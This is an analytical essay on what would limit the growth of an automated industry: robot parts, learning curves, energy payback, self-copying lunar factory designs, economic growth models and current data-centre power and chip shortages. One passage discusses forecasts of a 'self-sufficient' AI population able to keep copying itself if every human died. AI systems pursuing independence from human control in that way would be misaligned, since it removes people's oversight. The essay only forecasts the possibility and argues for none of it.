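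Gearbox makers can expand much faster than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if useful robots caused a sudden jump in demand. If all that growth came in the three years after the jump, output would double every 7 to 11 months. Their estimates assume human-run factories and largely leave out robots that help to make more robots, so an automated industry might grow faster.

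The supply of magnets for electric motors looks more fragile than the supply of the motors themselves. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists electric motors and standard bearings as low risks because carmakers and other industries already buy them in huge numbers. But China supplies 90 percent of the permanent magnets in those motors, while Japan and the United States supply only 3 percent each, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. The supply of precision bearings is less concentrated, with 40 percent coming from China, 25 percent from Japan and 20 percent from Germany.

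Actuators, which need magnets, account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*, so a country without magnets could hardly build robots at all. This limit is mainly political. Chinese factories already know how to make the magnets and could build more production lines, but a rival country starting its own industry would also have to learn how to make them.

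Robot makers have recently expanded very quickly. Koetsier reports in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* that the Chinese company Agibot took three years to ship its first 5,000 humanoids and three months to ship the next 5,000. That is faster than the whole world shipped them in 2025. Denain and Rivière warn against reading too much into such growth, because most buyers still want humanoids for research or publicity.

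### How costs fall with volume

Manufacturers usually get better at making something the more of it they make. An experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time total production to date doubles. If it takes h doublings to halve the cost, then after n doublings

cost = starting cost × 2^(−n/h)

Forethought collected estimates of h, the number of doublings needed to halve costs, from earlier research. For the whole economy h is about 3, so each doubling cuts costs by 21 percent. Estimates range from 1 to 10 for the chemical industry and from 2 to 10 for energy. An investment firm puts h at 1 for robots but does not publish its data. Forethought therefore expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost of making a robot halves, at which point their growth rate would also double.

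The next table shows how quickly the effect adds up if the first doubling takes a year and doubling time then falls in proportion to cost.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (h) | Fall in cost per doubling | Time for ten doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0% | 10 |
| 10 | 7% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic. Costs fell in the past partly because researchers elsewhere made discoveries and suppliers improved, which took time. An industry that doubled in a month would gain as much production experience as one that took five years, but it would have far less time for experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones. Cheaper machines also don't shorten the time it takes to cure concrete or finish a wafer.

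Chips have by far the steepest learning curve. Forethought's figure for Moore's law, the rise in the number of transistors on a chip, is 0.2, which means that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 97 percent. Most of that gain came from moving to new generations of chips, and a company cannot reach the next generation just by making more of the current one. If each generation still took five to seven years to develop, an industry that doubled every year would double several times per generation, and each doubling would cut costs much less.

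## Is energy the hard limit for an industry cut off from the human economy?

The case for energy as a hard limit is strongest for an industry with no link to the human economy. A company that buys electricity uses power stations that other people built, often decades ago, and fuel that was already in the ground. The price it pays is a poor guide to how much energy it would take to build the same supply again within a year or two. An isolated industry would have to build its supply that quickly, making all its power plants, and the factories that make them, out of its own output.

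### Growing without outside power

Suppose a solar-powered industry takes two years to produce as much energy as was used to build its equipment. If it reinvests all its energy, it can double every 1.4 years. Doubling every six months would take about 2.8 times as much energy as it produces. An industry that produces 1 megawatt can easily buy the missing 1.8 megawatts. After ten doublings it would have to buy 1.8 gigawatts, the output of two large reactors, and after twenty it would need about half of the electricity the world now generates. Buying power can therefore speed up growth only while the industry is small, and an industry cut off from the human economy can't buy power at all.

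An isolated industry could even shrink. If equipment lasts L years, wear reduces the growth rate that the payback time T and the share u of power for other uses allow:

g = (1 − u)/T − 1/L

The industry grows only if T is less than (1 − u)L. If T is two years and equipment lasts 25 years, replacing worn-out equipment takes only 8 percent of the power. But an isolated industry might have to start with much cruder equipment. If T rose to ten years and the equipment lasted only five, the industry would shrink by 10 percent a year even if it used all its power to make equipment. Neither better planning nor more robots of the same kind would reverse the decline, since the robots would also need replacing. The industry would need equipment that took less energy to make, handled more power or lasted longer.

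Living things also grow faster on energy that something else has captured. *E. coli* bacteria can double in about 20 minutes if they have plenty of sugar, while the fastest known bacteria that live on light need more than an hour. Freitas and Merkle estimate that each new *E. coli* cell takes about three times its own weight in glucose, or 48 MJ per kilogram of new cells.

### Closing the loop on matter, energy and information

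Engineers use the word closure for the degree to which a system can do without imports. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 study of a self-copying lunar factory, distinguishes three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can make all its own materials and parts, energy closure if it can generate enough energy in the right form, and information closure if it can direct and control all the work.

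Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that full matter closure is possible as long as each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. Every part needs a machine to make it, and every machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 10,000 kinds of part. If the machines that make them add 5,000 new kinds, the machines for those add another 2,500, and each later round also adds half as many as the last, the total approaches 20,000 and the list ends. If each round added as many new kinds as the last, the list would never end.

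Obtaining every material locally (matter closure) can make it harder for an industry to supply all its own energy (energy closure). Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that a factory on the Moon would have to process 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of equipment to obtain all 84 elements in their estimate for American industry. NASA's design uses 18 elements and needs only 45 kg of soil per kilogram of equipment. If digging up and separating each kilogram of soil took 1 MJ, for illustration, each kilogram of equipment would require nearly 3,000 MJ with 84 elements, but 45 MJ with NASA's 18. In either case, 2 to 14 kg of soil would supply more than 90 percent of the material, so most of the soil is processed to obtain the small remainder. Designers therefore often plan to import the last 4 to 10 percent, which they call "vitamin parts".

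The space engineer Ellery defines energy closure as generating more energy than the system needs to be built and run. He suggests several ways to achieve it, such as using sunlight directly as heat for chemical processing, so that solar cells have to supply less of the energy.

### NASA's self-copying factory

NASA's team aimed to design a lunar factory that would supply all its own materials and energy. A 100-tonne seed would land on the Moon, unfold into a disc 120 metres across and make another 100 tonnes of equipment in one working year. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

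The factory would nominally need 1.7 megawatts, supplied by a roof of solar cells weighing 22 tonnes. At that power, making 100 tonnes of equipment in a year would take about 540 MJ per kilogram, over five times the rough figure of 100 MJ for machinery on Earth. The estimates range widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mainly because the team did not know how much power it would take to separate the soil into its elements. About 15 megawatts of sunlight would fall on the disc. The solar roof could realistically convert the roughly 11 percent needed to meet the nominal demand, but not the 75 percent needed at the top of the range. A factory that needed that much power would have to build a roof several times as large.

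At the nominal demand, the roof is 22 percent of the mass the factory has to copy. If the factory could get its power without the roof, it would have 78 tonnes to make and could copy itself about 28 percent faster. That is close to the 30 percent that free energy adds to growth in Binder's model of the American economy, but both figures are rough and may agree by chance.

The design also includes a plant for making computer chips. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant would weigh 7 tonnes and draw about 20 kilowatts, and the central computer would draw another 37. On these figures, electronics would be a smaller burden than the power supply. But the team planned for 1980 chips, and Freitas and Gilbreath call their numbers crude estimates meant to prove a principle.

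### Starting with 12 tonnes

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with much less. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It uses poor alloys to make cruder machines that weigh about 2.5 times as much for the same work, and later generations gradually improve on them. After about 20 years and 12 tonnes of launches, the Moon would have 156 tonnes of equipment and need nothing more from Earth. With 41 tonnes of launches and faster manufacturing, it could have as much as 40,000 tonnes.

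Power is among the easiest things to make in this plan. The first set includes a machine weighing less than 200 kg that makes solar cells from lunar soil, and from then on the industry has far more power than it needs. The whole set uses 64 kilowatts to make 4 kg of parts an hour, or 58 MJ per kilogram. That is about a ninth of NASA's figure, partly because the 64 kilowatts do not include heat supplied by mirrors.

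The speed of the 3D printers matters much more. The plan assumes each one prints 0.5 kg an hour, but commercial printers produced only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote. At that speed, each generation might need ten years to make the next. They suggest casting most parts in moulds instead of printing them.

The number of sunny hours also has a large effect, even on an industry with plenty of solar cells, if it cannot run at night. Near the poles, where the sun rarely sets, the machines could run 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent elsewhere. Running 40 percent of the time instead of 70 reduces the final size of the industry by more than a factor of ten, because each generation makes less equipment for the next. Over five generations, (40/70)⁵ is about one-sixteenth.

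Electronics take the longest to replace with local products. They make up only about 5 percent of the first set's weight, but the Moon would import all its chips until the fifth generation. Metzger and colleagues insist on eventually making them locally because imports would grow as fast as the industry. Even if imports were only 1 percent of the industry's weight, doubling an industry of 40,000 tonnes would take 400 tonnes of them, about ten times everything launched until then. Making chips requires dust-free laboratories, and the plan includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build them. Probably its most optimistic assumption is that within a couple of decades robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth.

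### Doing without modern chips

Other designers avoid making chips. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a 70 kg spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print about 70 percent of its own weight. Its copies would use computers, sensors and wiring that it had brought from Earth.

The probe would also carry solar cells for its copies, so power does not always come before electronics. This is mostly because printers that can make solar cells or circuits weigh over 100 kg, more than the whole probe. Borgue and Hein rule out nuclear power because asteroids contain less than one part per million of uranium and thorium, and enriching uranium would take still more equipment.

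*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes replacing most electronics with mechanical computers, which robots could make using 18th- and 19th-century methods. Semiconductors would require pure materials and micrometre precision. The system would still need a few supplies from Earth and would stop copying itself when they ran out.

Ellery concludes in *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible, and proposes vacuum tubes instead. The tubes could be made from lunar materials, but *To evolve or not to evolve* concedes that tubes are too bulky for complex circuits. They also use a lot of power. ENIAC, a 1940s computer, drew about 150 kilowatts for 18,000 tubes, or about 8 watts each. At that rate, replacing one million-transistor chip with tubes would take 8 megawatts, nearly five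 times the demand of NASA's entire factory. Tubes could control simple robots, but an industry run by modern AI could not use them.

| Design | Starting weight | Solar cells | Electronics | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100 tonnes | Made on site | Made on site | One copy per working year |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, 12–41 with later launches | Made on site from the start | Chips imported until the fifth generation | Independent after about 20 years |
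| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg | Imported | Imported | Stops when imported parts run out |

Because of launch costs, any sensible plan would make power locally and import chips, even if the two were equally hard to make. We therefore can't conclude from these designs that power is easier to produce locally than electronics. Chips weigh almost nothing, while energy is very heavy to ship. Copying NASA's factory once with oil from Earth would take at least 1,200 tonnes of oil, 12 times the factory's own weight, plus more than three times as much oxygen to burn it.

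Still, weight only partly explains these choices. Ellery rejects transistors even for an industry meant to maintain itself from local resources, and Metzger and colleagues keep importing chips even as the cost of launching them rises. A solar cell is also much simpler than a chip. It has no fine pattern, and a small flaw that could ruin a processor usually lowers a solar cell's output only slightly. These designs are therefore moderate evidence that modern electronics are harder than power for an isolated industry to produce.

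### Why the Moon is a poor guide

A flat panel near the Moon's equator receives about 430 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, twice as much as one in a sunny desert on Earth. It needs no protection from wind or rain, and the vacuum makes it easier to deposit the thin layers of metal and silicon in solar cells. The drawback is the long night. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery prefers nuclear reactors that run on lunar fuel, because they would supply power day and night.

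Almost everything takes more energy on the Moon than on Earth. The Moon has no coal or gas, and no air to burn them in. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) puts the energy needed to extract and store a kilogram of oxygen from lunar rock at 24.3 kilowatt-hours (87 MJ). A kilogram of water takes at least 3.2 kilowatt-hours if the soil contains 5 percent ice, and 9.9 if it contains 1 percent. On Earth, both take almost no energy to obtain. A lunar industry also needs pure chemicals, electrodes and measurement standards, which are easy to leave out of a design.

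An isolated industry on Earth could also use much heavier equipment, because nobody would have to launch it. The lunar designs probably make solar power look easier than it would be on Earth, but make supplying energy overall look harder.

### Cut off on Earth

The best-known design for an isolated industry on Earth is Lackner and Wendt's colony of desert robots, the auxons. It would start at the size of a football field and double every six months, according to Discover. Lackner and Wendt looked for a bottleneck and found none. They expected so much spare solar power that they accepted chemistry that wasted energy. The ovens would reach more than 2,000°C and extract iron from dirt that is only 5 percent iron, compared with 30 percent in a good mine.

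An energy budget does suggest a limit on how fast the auxon colony could double. To double in six months, the colony would have to recover the energy used to build it in about 0.72 years. In that time, a square metre of good modern panel in a desert yields around 900 MJ, which would have to cover the energy needed to make the panel and its share of the ovens, tracks and robots. By the totals that Beck cites, building a modern solar plant takes about 3,500 MJ of primary energy per square metre of panel, which the colony could at best replace with about 1,200 MJ of its own electricity. Because this is more than 900 MJ, the colony would need lighter panels than today's to double every six months, even if the robots and ovens took no energy.

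The auxons' materials are uncertain too. The ovens would recycle their own chemicals and yield the ten most common elements in topsoil. But Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never listed which elements the robots would contain or showed that a colony could make its own chips from them.

An industry with access to coal or gas could start faster. Boilers and steam turbines are mostly steel and copper, and furnaces can use heat from fuel without first turning it into electricity. Wind turbines don't need pure silicon, although their blades and large bearings take skill to make. A nuclear reactor would be a poor first choice because it would take too long to build.

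Binder's whole-economy model is useful for comparing these options because its economy relies entirely on its own output. At the growth rates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a thousandfold expansion would take six years with the present energy supply and 14 with today's solar panels, not counting construction delays. Starting with fuel would save years, as long as the deposits lasted and the industry's owners accepted the emissions.

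The industry would also have to power its own computers. If the server that replaces 130 workers in Binder's model draws 10 kilowatts, it uses less than 80 watts per worker replaced. American manufacturers use nearly 40 kilowatts of energy per employee, so computing would add only about 0.2 percent to the industry's energy use. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, near the top of the plausible range, it would add about 20 percent. That might slow an isolated industry noticeably, but computers would still use much less power than the furnaces and machines. These figures exclude the power needed to train better AI models.

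### How small could it be?

Nobody knows how small an independent industry could be, as Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge, although they chose 100 tonnes for theirs. They had practical reasons not to go much lower. For example, below about a tonne, a chemical plant of the type they chose stops getting proportionally lighter as its output falls. Metzger and colleagues also find that their industry levels off near 100 tonnes just before it becomes independent, and they take this as support for the earlier figure. The agreement is weak evidence, since neither group designed every machine in detail and a single modern EUV lithography machine weighs more than 100 tonnes.

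Some designs are far smaller. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a metal box about a metre across, weighing 50 kg and full of robot arms and machine tools. A reader commented that the first system should be much larger. The designer replied that the simplifications were meant to let it copy itself quickly, but that its output had to be worth more than its inputs. This is the net-surplus condition measured in money. A workshop that meets it by buying its inputs may still be unable to supply its own chips or power.

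At the other extreme, the only industry that certainly makes everything it needs is the whole world's. Freitas and Merkle cite American industry as proof that full closure of materials and energy is possible, but it is no longer a good example because the United States imports many of the metals and chips it uses. Everything humans have built weighs about ten billion times as much as NASA's seed, so the known limits on the minimum size of a self-sufficient industry are very far apart.

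Recent discussion has focused on the number of workers, human or robot. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. It would have to run the mines, chip plants and power stations by itself. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 percent, in the debate by Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

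Neither Cotra nor Lee names energy as the main obstacle for an industry cut off from the human economy. Cotra expects such an industry to need millions of workers, nearly all of them robots. Lee thinks tens of millions of people would still have to help, because mines, forests and cables are scattered around the world and each involve some work that robots can't do. He also doubts that AI would have the skills of the engineers who keep chip plants running. Cotra replies that companies will pay to train AI on those skills, and that later systems should learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

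Industry on that scale would still take a lot of power. A million robots that each did the work of four people would need about 160 gigawatts if the work took as much energy as it does in American factories. Supplying that from a sunny desert would take about 4,000 km² of solar panels, or 1,000 gigawatts of peak capacity, before adding any storage. An industry that needed millions of robots to make its own chips would have to build most of that capacity before it became independent.

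The repair problem Lee raises would also increase energy use. He imagines a robot that works for a week before it has to go back to the factory. If a 70 kg robot takes 100 MJ per kilogram to make and lasts five years, replacing it takes an average of 44 watts. If it lasted a week and could not be repaired, replacing it would take nearly 12 kilowatts, far more than it would use to move. An industry that is bad at making durable machines may therefore run short of energy, even with excellent power plants.

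### What stops growth and what slows it

Freitas and Gilbreath propose testing a design by asking whether the system can make every part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Chips are the part the system is most likely to be unable to make. An industry that can't make chips can't copy itself once its supply runs out, however much power it has. Energy usually affects how fast an industry can make parts. With half as much power, it can still copy itself, but more slowly, unless that is too little to replace what wears out.

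Energy would also be the most urgent need after a sudden break with the human economy, even if chips were much harder to make. Many gas-fired power stations would stop soon after their pipelines lost pressure, while the chips in a data centre could last for years.

Once an isolated industry can make everything it needs, today's solar panels would slow its growth more than anything else. In Binder's model, they account for about three-quarters of the time the economy takes to reproduce itself, while computing accounts for only about 1 percent. The reader of Forethought's paper who called solar payback a hard limit is right about this case. If the industry used fuel, or panels as light as those in Binder's design, power would no longer account for most of that time.

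An industry that can't yet make chips could grow for a while on a stockpile of them. Ignoring replacements, a stockpile 1,000 times as large as the number of chips the industry started with would last for about ten doublings, or 14 years at the pace today's solar panels allow. But one more doubling would take as many chips as all the earlier ones combined. A stockpile can therefore give the industry time to learn chipmaking, and more time if its power supply grows slowly.

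## What would run short first in a build-out from today's economy?

Automated industry would almost certainly start inside the human economy, buying power, metal and machines from existing companies. It could not double every year at first, because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services and makes too little of the machinery and metal that rapid growth requires.

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery, metals and construction make up a far larger share of output than they do now. An economy twice the size of today's, with this mix of output, would produce 34 times as much machinery as now, 23 times as much metal and eight times as much construction. Machinery makers would have to double their output about five times while the whole economy doubled once.

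### A slow first doubling

Binder first illustrates the problem with a single automated industry that grows alongside the existing economy. Investors put a fraction i of today's yearly output Y into it, and it reinvests everything it makes, growing at a rate g. Its capital K then follows

dK/dt = gK + iY

If producing a year's output takes capital worth κ years of output, the new industry matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

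t = ln(1 + gκ/i) / g

Americans now spend roughly 13 percent of output on buildings, equipment and housing. If investors put that share into the new industry, g is 0.6 a year and κ is 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, although an industry growing at 0.6 a year doubles every 14 months. If they put in only 0.1 percent, the first doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder gives about five years and about twelve for these two cases. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the new industry soon supplies most of its own capital.

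Binder also modelled the transition in more detail, using the 2017 statistics for 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. The planner has to keep consumption at or above today's level, and wants the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix of industries. In the notation of the earlier growth equation, with k for each industry's capacity and c for consumption, the planner's choices must satisfy

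x ≤ k and B × dk/dt ≤ x − Ax − Dk − c

No industry can produce more than its capacity, and some of what it produces must supply other industries, replace worn-out equipment or be consumed. Only the rest can be used to build new capacity, and today the rest includes very little machinery.

Machinery and metals double within months in this model. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity and gas supply, are the slowest of the key industries, taking 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now. The table shows what happens if plants run day and night.

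| Average construction lag | Most of output that owners can reinvest | First doubling of utilities (years) | Second doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Half a year | No limit | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Half a year | 50% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Half a year | 30% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| One year | No limit | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| One year | 30% | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second takes roughly half as long, because by then the economy makes far more machinery. Without lags, the third takes 1.1 years, close to the steady doubling time of just under a year.

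The planner cannot save much time by dismantling existing buildings and equipment. Those in America are worth about $50 trillion, but most produce things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use in a factory. Even recovering an unrealistically large share of their value would make utilities double only a few months sooner.

In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. That fits the supply of parts reasonably well, since Denain and Rivière estimate that gearbox makers could equip 5 to 15 million humanoids a year after a sudden jump in demand. But the model does not represent gearboxes or advanced chips separately, so it could not show a shortage of either.

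The planner also knows that growth will continue and never delays building. Real investors might take years to be convinced of that, and early robot crews would still be learning to build. But the economy may already have moved towards automation and capital goods by the time machines can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

### Why power doubles last

People who think energy is the limit can cite this result, because power grows more slowly than any other key industry. Their opponents can reply that a shortage of machinery and construction delays power, and would do so even if power plants took no energy to make.

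The model supports the second explanation, at least for the present mix of energy sources. Based on Binder's payback times, today's power stations and the oil and gas fields that feed them could double in about seven weeks if nothing else limited them. In the model, utilities take 2.4 years to double even without construction lags, because the planner first has to expand the industries that make turbines, pipes and buildings.

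Slow growth in electricity supply also does not prove that power is limiting the rest of the economy. A planner who needs 34 times as much machinery but only about twice as much electricity will expand machinery first, even if power plants are easy to build. Binder also finds that reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up the transition, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

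Power is at a disadvantage because utilities are already a large part of the economy, which leaves little slack to redirect towards growth, and because they need a lot of equipment for what they produce. Power plants that needed less equipment would leave more of the scarce machinery for everything else. The argument that energy limits growth would be much stronger in an economy that relied on today's solar panels, which have an energy payback time of 1.6 years. At that rate, a power industry that supplied its own energy could double at most once every 13 months, even with plentiful machinery.

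### Cheap electricity, long waits

The data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026 is a real test of what runs short first, because AI companies have been trying to double their computing capacity every year with ample funding. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the cost of its buildings and chips. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of this (7 percent) and servers for 60 percent, according to theCUBE Research.

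TheCUBE Research calls the 7 percent figure for electricity misleading because the cost of chips dominates the total. One analyst estimates that, with chip costs excluded, electricity makes up about 30 percent of a data centre's cash operating costs at moderate use and more at heavy use. That share is relevant to an owner deciding whether to keep old chips running. The 7 percent is the right figure for a company deciding whether to build, because it still has to buy the chips.

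For such a company, a delay costs far more than expensive power. A finished one-gigawatt site without electricity still costs about $7.9 billion a year, or $22 million a day. Paying double for electricity for a whole year would cost an extra $0.6 billion, about the same as four weeks of idleness. (The owner could limit the loss by ordering the servers later, but would still lose the revenue.)

Yet companies that could easily pay double often have to wait for years. The median American power plant took 55 months to get a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Grid operators have to study how each new plant would change power flows, and then often build new lines. They handle applications in order of arrival, and developers file many they never intend to pursue. Developers have withdrawn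 72 percent of the applications submitted since 2000.

Data centres wait in a separate queue that has the same problem. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, where total demand has never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts. Many of those projects probably exist only as applications.

The queue for gas turbines is better evidence of a physical shortage. Buyers wait up to five years, and yearly demand for gas-fired capacity has passed 100 gigawatts, triple its pre-pandemic level (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). The American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy has sold its production until its 2028 financial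 year, and one of its executives told S&P Global that the market was "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained".

Before 2022, buyers waited 18 to 24 months for a large turbine, according to the trade site Clean Power Press. The site reports a current wait of 24 to 36 months for the large transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Its figures are less reliable than the manufacturers' own, but the two sources agree on turbines.

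The turbine shortage also provides a rough check on Binder's four years. The United States uses nearly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Doubling that with gas plants alone would take about five years of worldwide turbine orders at today's rate, even if every plant ran constantly and no other country received any turbines. Manufacturers deliver fewer turbines than customers order, so they would have to expand considerably to meet Binder's schedule.

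### Why a high price has not ended the shortage

Turbine makers have raised their prices. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to *GE Vernova's order backlog reaches $197 billion* (2026), on the Russian site ServerNews. So far, higher prices have done little to discourage buyers or encourage producers, which is how they normally end a shortage.

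Data-centre companies hardly notice the price increase because electricity is a small part of their costs, so they keep ordering and the queue gets longer. When supply cannot grow for several years, most buyers have to wait even though they can all afford the higher price.

Turbine manufacturers have been slow to respond because a new factory takes decades to pay for itself. In the early 2000s, they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and the unused capacity nearly bankrupted them, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. The same essay argues that makers of transformers and switchgear have similar reasons for caution. Even if AI companies are certain that demand will keep growing, their suppliers would lose the most if it didn't.

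Binder's model leaves out this hesitation. It also groups machinery makers into a few broad industries, so it cannot show a shortage of turbine factories. His estimate of four to five years may therefore be too short for power in particular. He does expect a boom to begin with rising prices for physical goods and competition for machinery, and the turbine market now looks like that.

### What builders do instead

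Companies that cannot wait for the grid often generate their own power. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centres are considering generating their own power, although it is usually more expensive and less reliable than grid power. It can also harm people nearby. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after the turbines arrived.

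Another option is to use the grid's spare capacity. Operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent. That equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. He also notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and training a large model needs steady power.

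Texas has a similar arrangement with power plants. By default, its main grid connects them before it has finished reinforcing the lines, on condition that they switch off when the lines are full. Peak solar output there rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 gigawatts in September 2025, doubling about every 20 months. Batteries grew from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts over roughly the same period. This growth shows that much of the wait in other states comes from the rules for connecting plants. But developers bought the panels from factories elsewhere, so it isn't a measure of how fast a solar industry could grow on its own energy.

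### Is power holding back AI?

Analysts disagree about how serious the power shortage is. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* warns of a "severe near-term supply crunch", and the heads of several AI companies have said they would build more if they could get the electricity. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up, because companies that can pay for chips can also pay for power. The turbine queue shows that this argument is incomplete, but companies have more than one way to buy electricity.

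Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that power in the United States would not be a problem. In the interview, *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (March 2026), he counted more than 16 kinds of supplier that could provide it. A shortage of large turbines matters less if data centres can use other equipment, even if that equipment burns more fuel.

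The growth of AI computing supports the optimists so far. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. Companies may have bought some of those chips before they had the power to run them, but the power capacity of the largest single data centre has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Chips also become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to the same page, so 2.5 times the computing needs only about 1.8 times the power.

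AI has been able to grow this fast partly because it still uses only a few percent of American electricity, so it can draw on spare capacity and outbid other customers. If its share is 3 percent and its demand doubles every year, in five years it would need almost as much electricity as the whole country uses now. In Binder's model, even a fully automated economy needs four to five years to double its power supply once. We therefore can't infer much from AI's growth so far about what happens when a fast-growing industry uses a large share of the electricity supply.

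### Chips and memory

Chips have been scarce throughout the same period. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Memory has become so expensive that it is raising the prices of phones and personal computers, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. If power were clearly the tighter limit, unsold chips should be piling up, but there is no sign of that.

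The value of old chips also suggests that chips are in short supply. Patel says that Nvidia's H100, a processor introduced in 2022, is worth more now than three years ago, and attributes the increase to better AI models, which make each chip's work more valuable. If companies had plenty of chips and too little power, they would replace their H100s with newer processors that do more work per watt, and the old ones would lose value. This evidence is not conclusive, because a working H100 usually comes with a power connection, which may account for some of its value.

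Patel expects the limit to move further towards chipmaking, and by 2030 to ASML's EUV lithography machines. He estimates that making a gigawatt of AI chips a year requires three and a half machines and that production could reach 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, which would take about 700 machines. The 300 or so that chipmakers had at the end of 2025 could supply about 85 gigawatts a year if used only for AI chips. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of only about 30 gigawatts at that time, so EUV machines were probably not yet the main limit, and memory was a more immediate one.

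A company without a grid connection can move to another site, buy small generators or agree to switch off at peak times. A memory shortage is harder to work around, because every AI system needs memory and a new memory factory takes years to build. Power shortages therefore seem to have delayed particular data centres more than they have slowed AI computing as a whole.

An automated industry would face both shortages at the start. Robots could eventually staff new turbine and transformer factories, but someone would have to order those factories several years before the power was needed. Neither the energy used to make the turbines nor their price would matter much.
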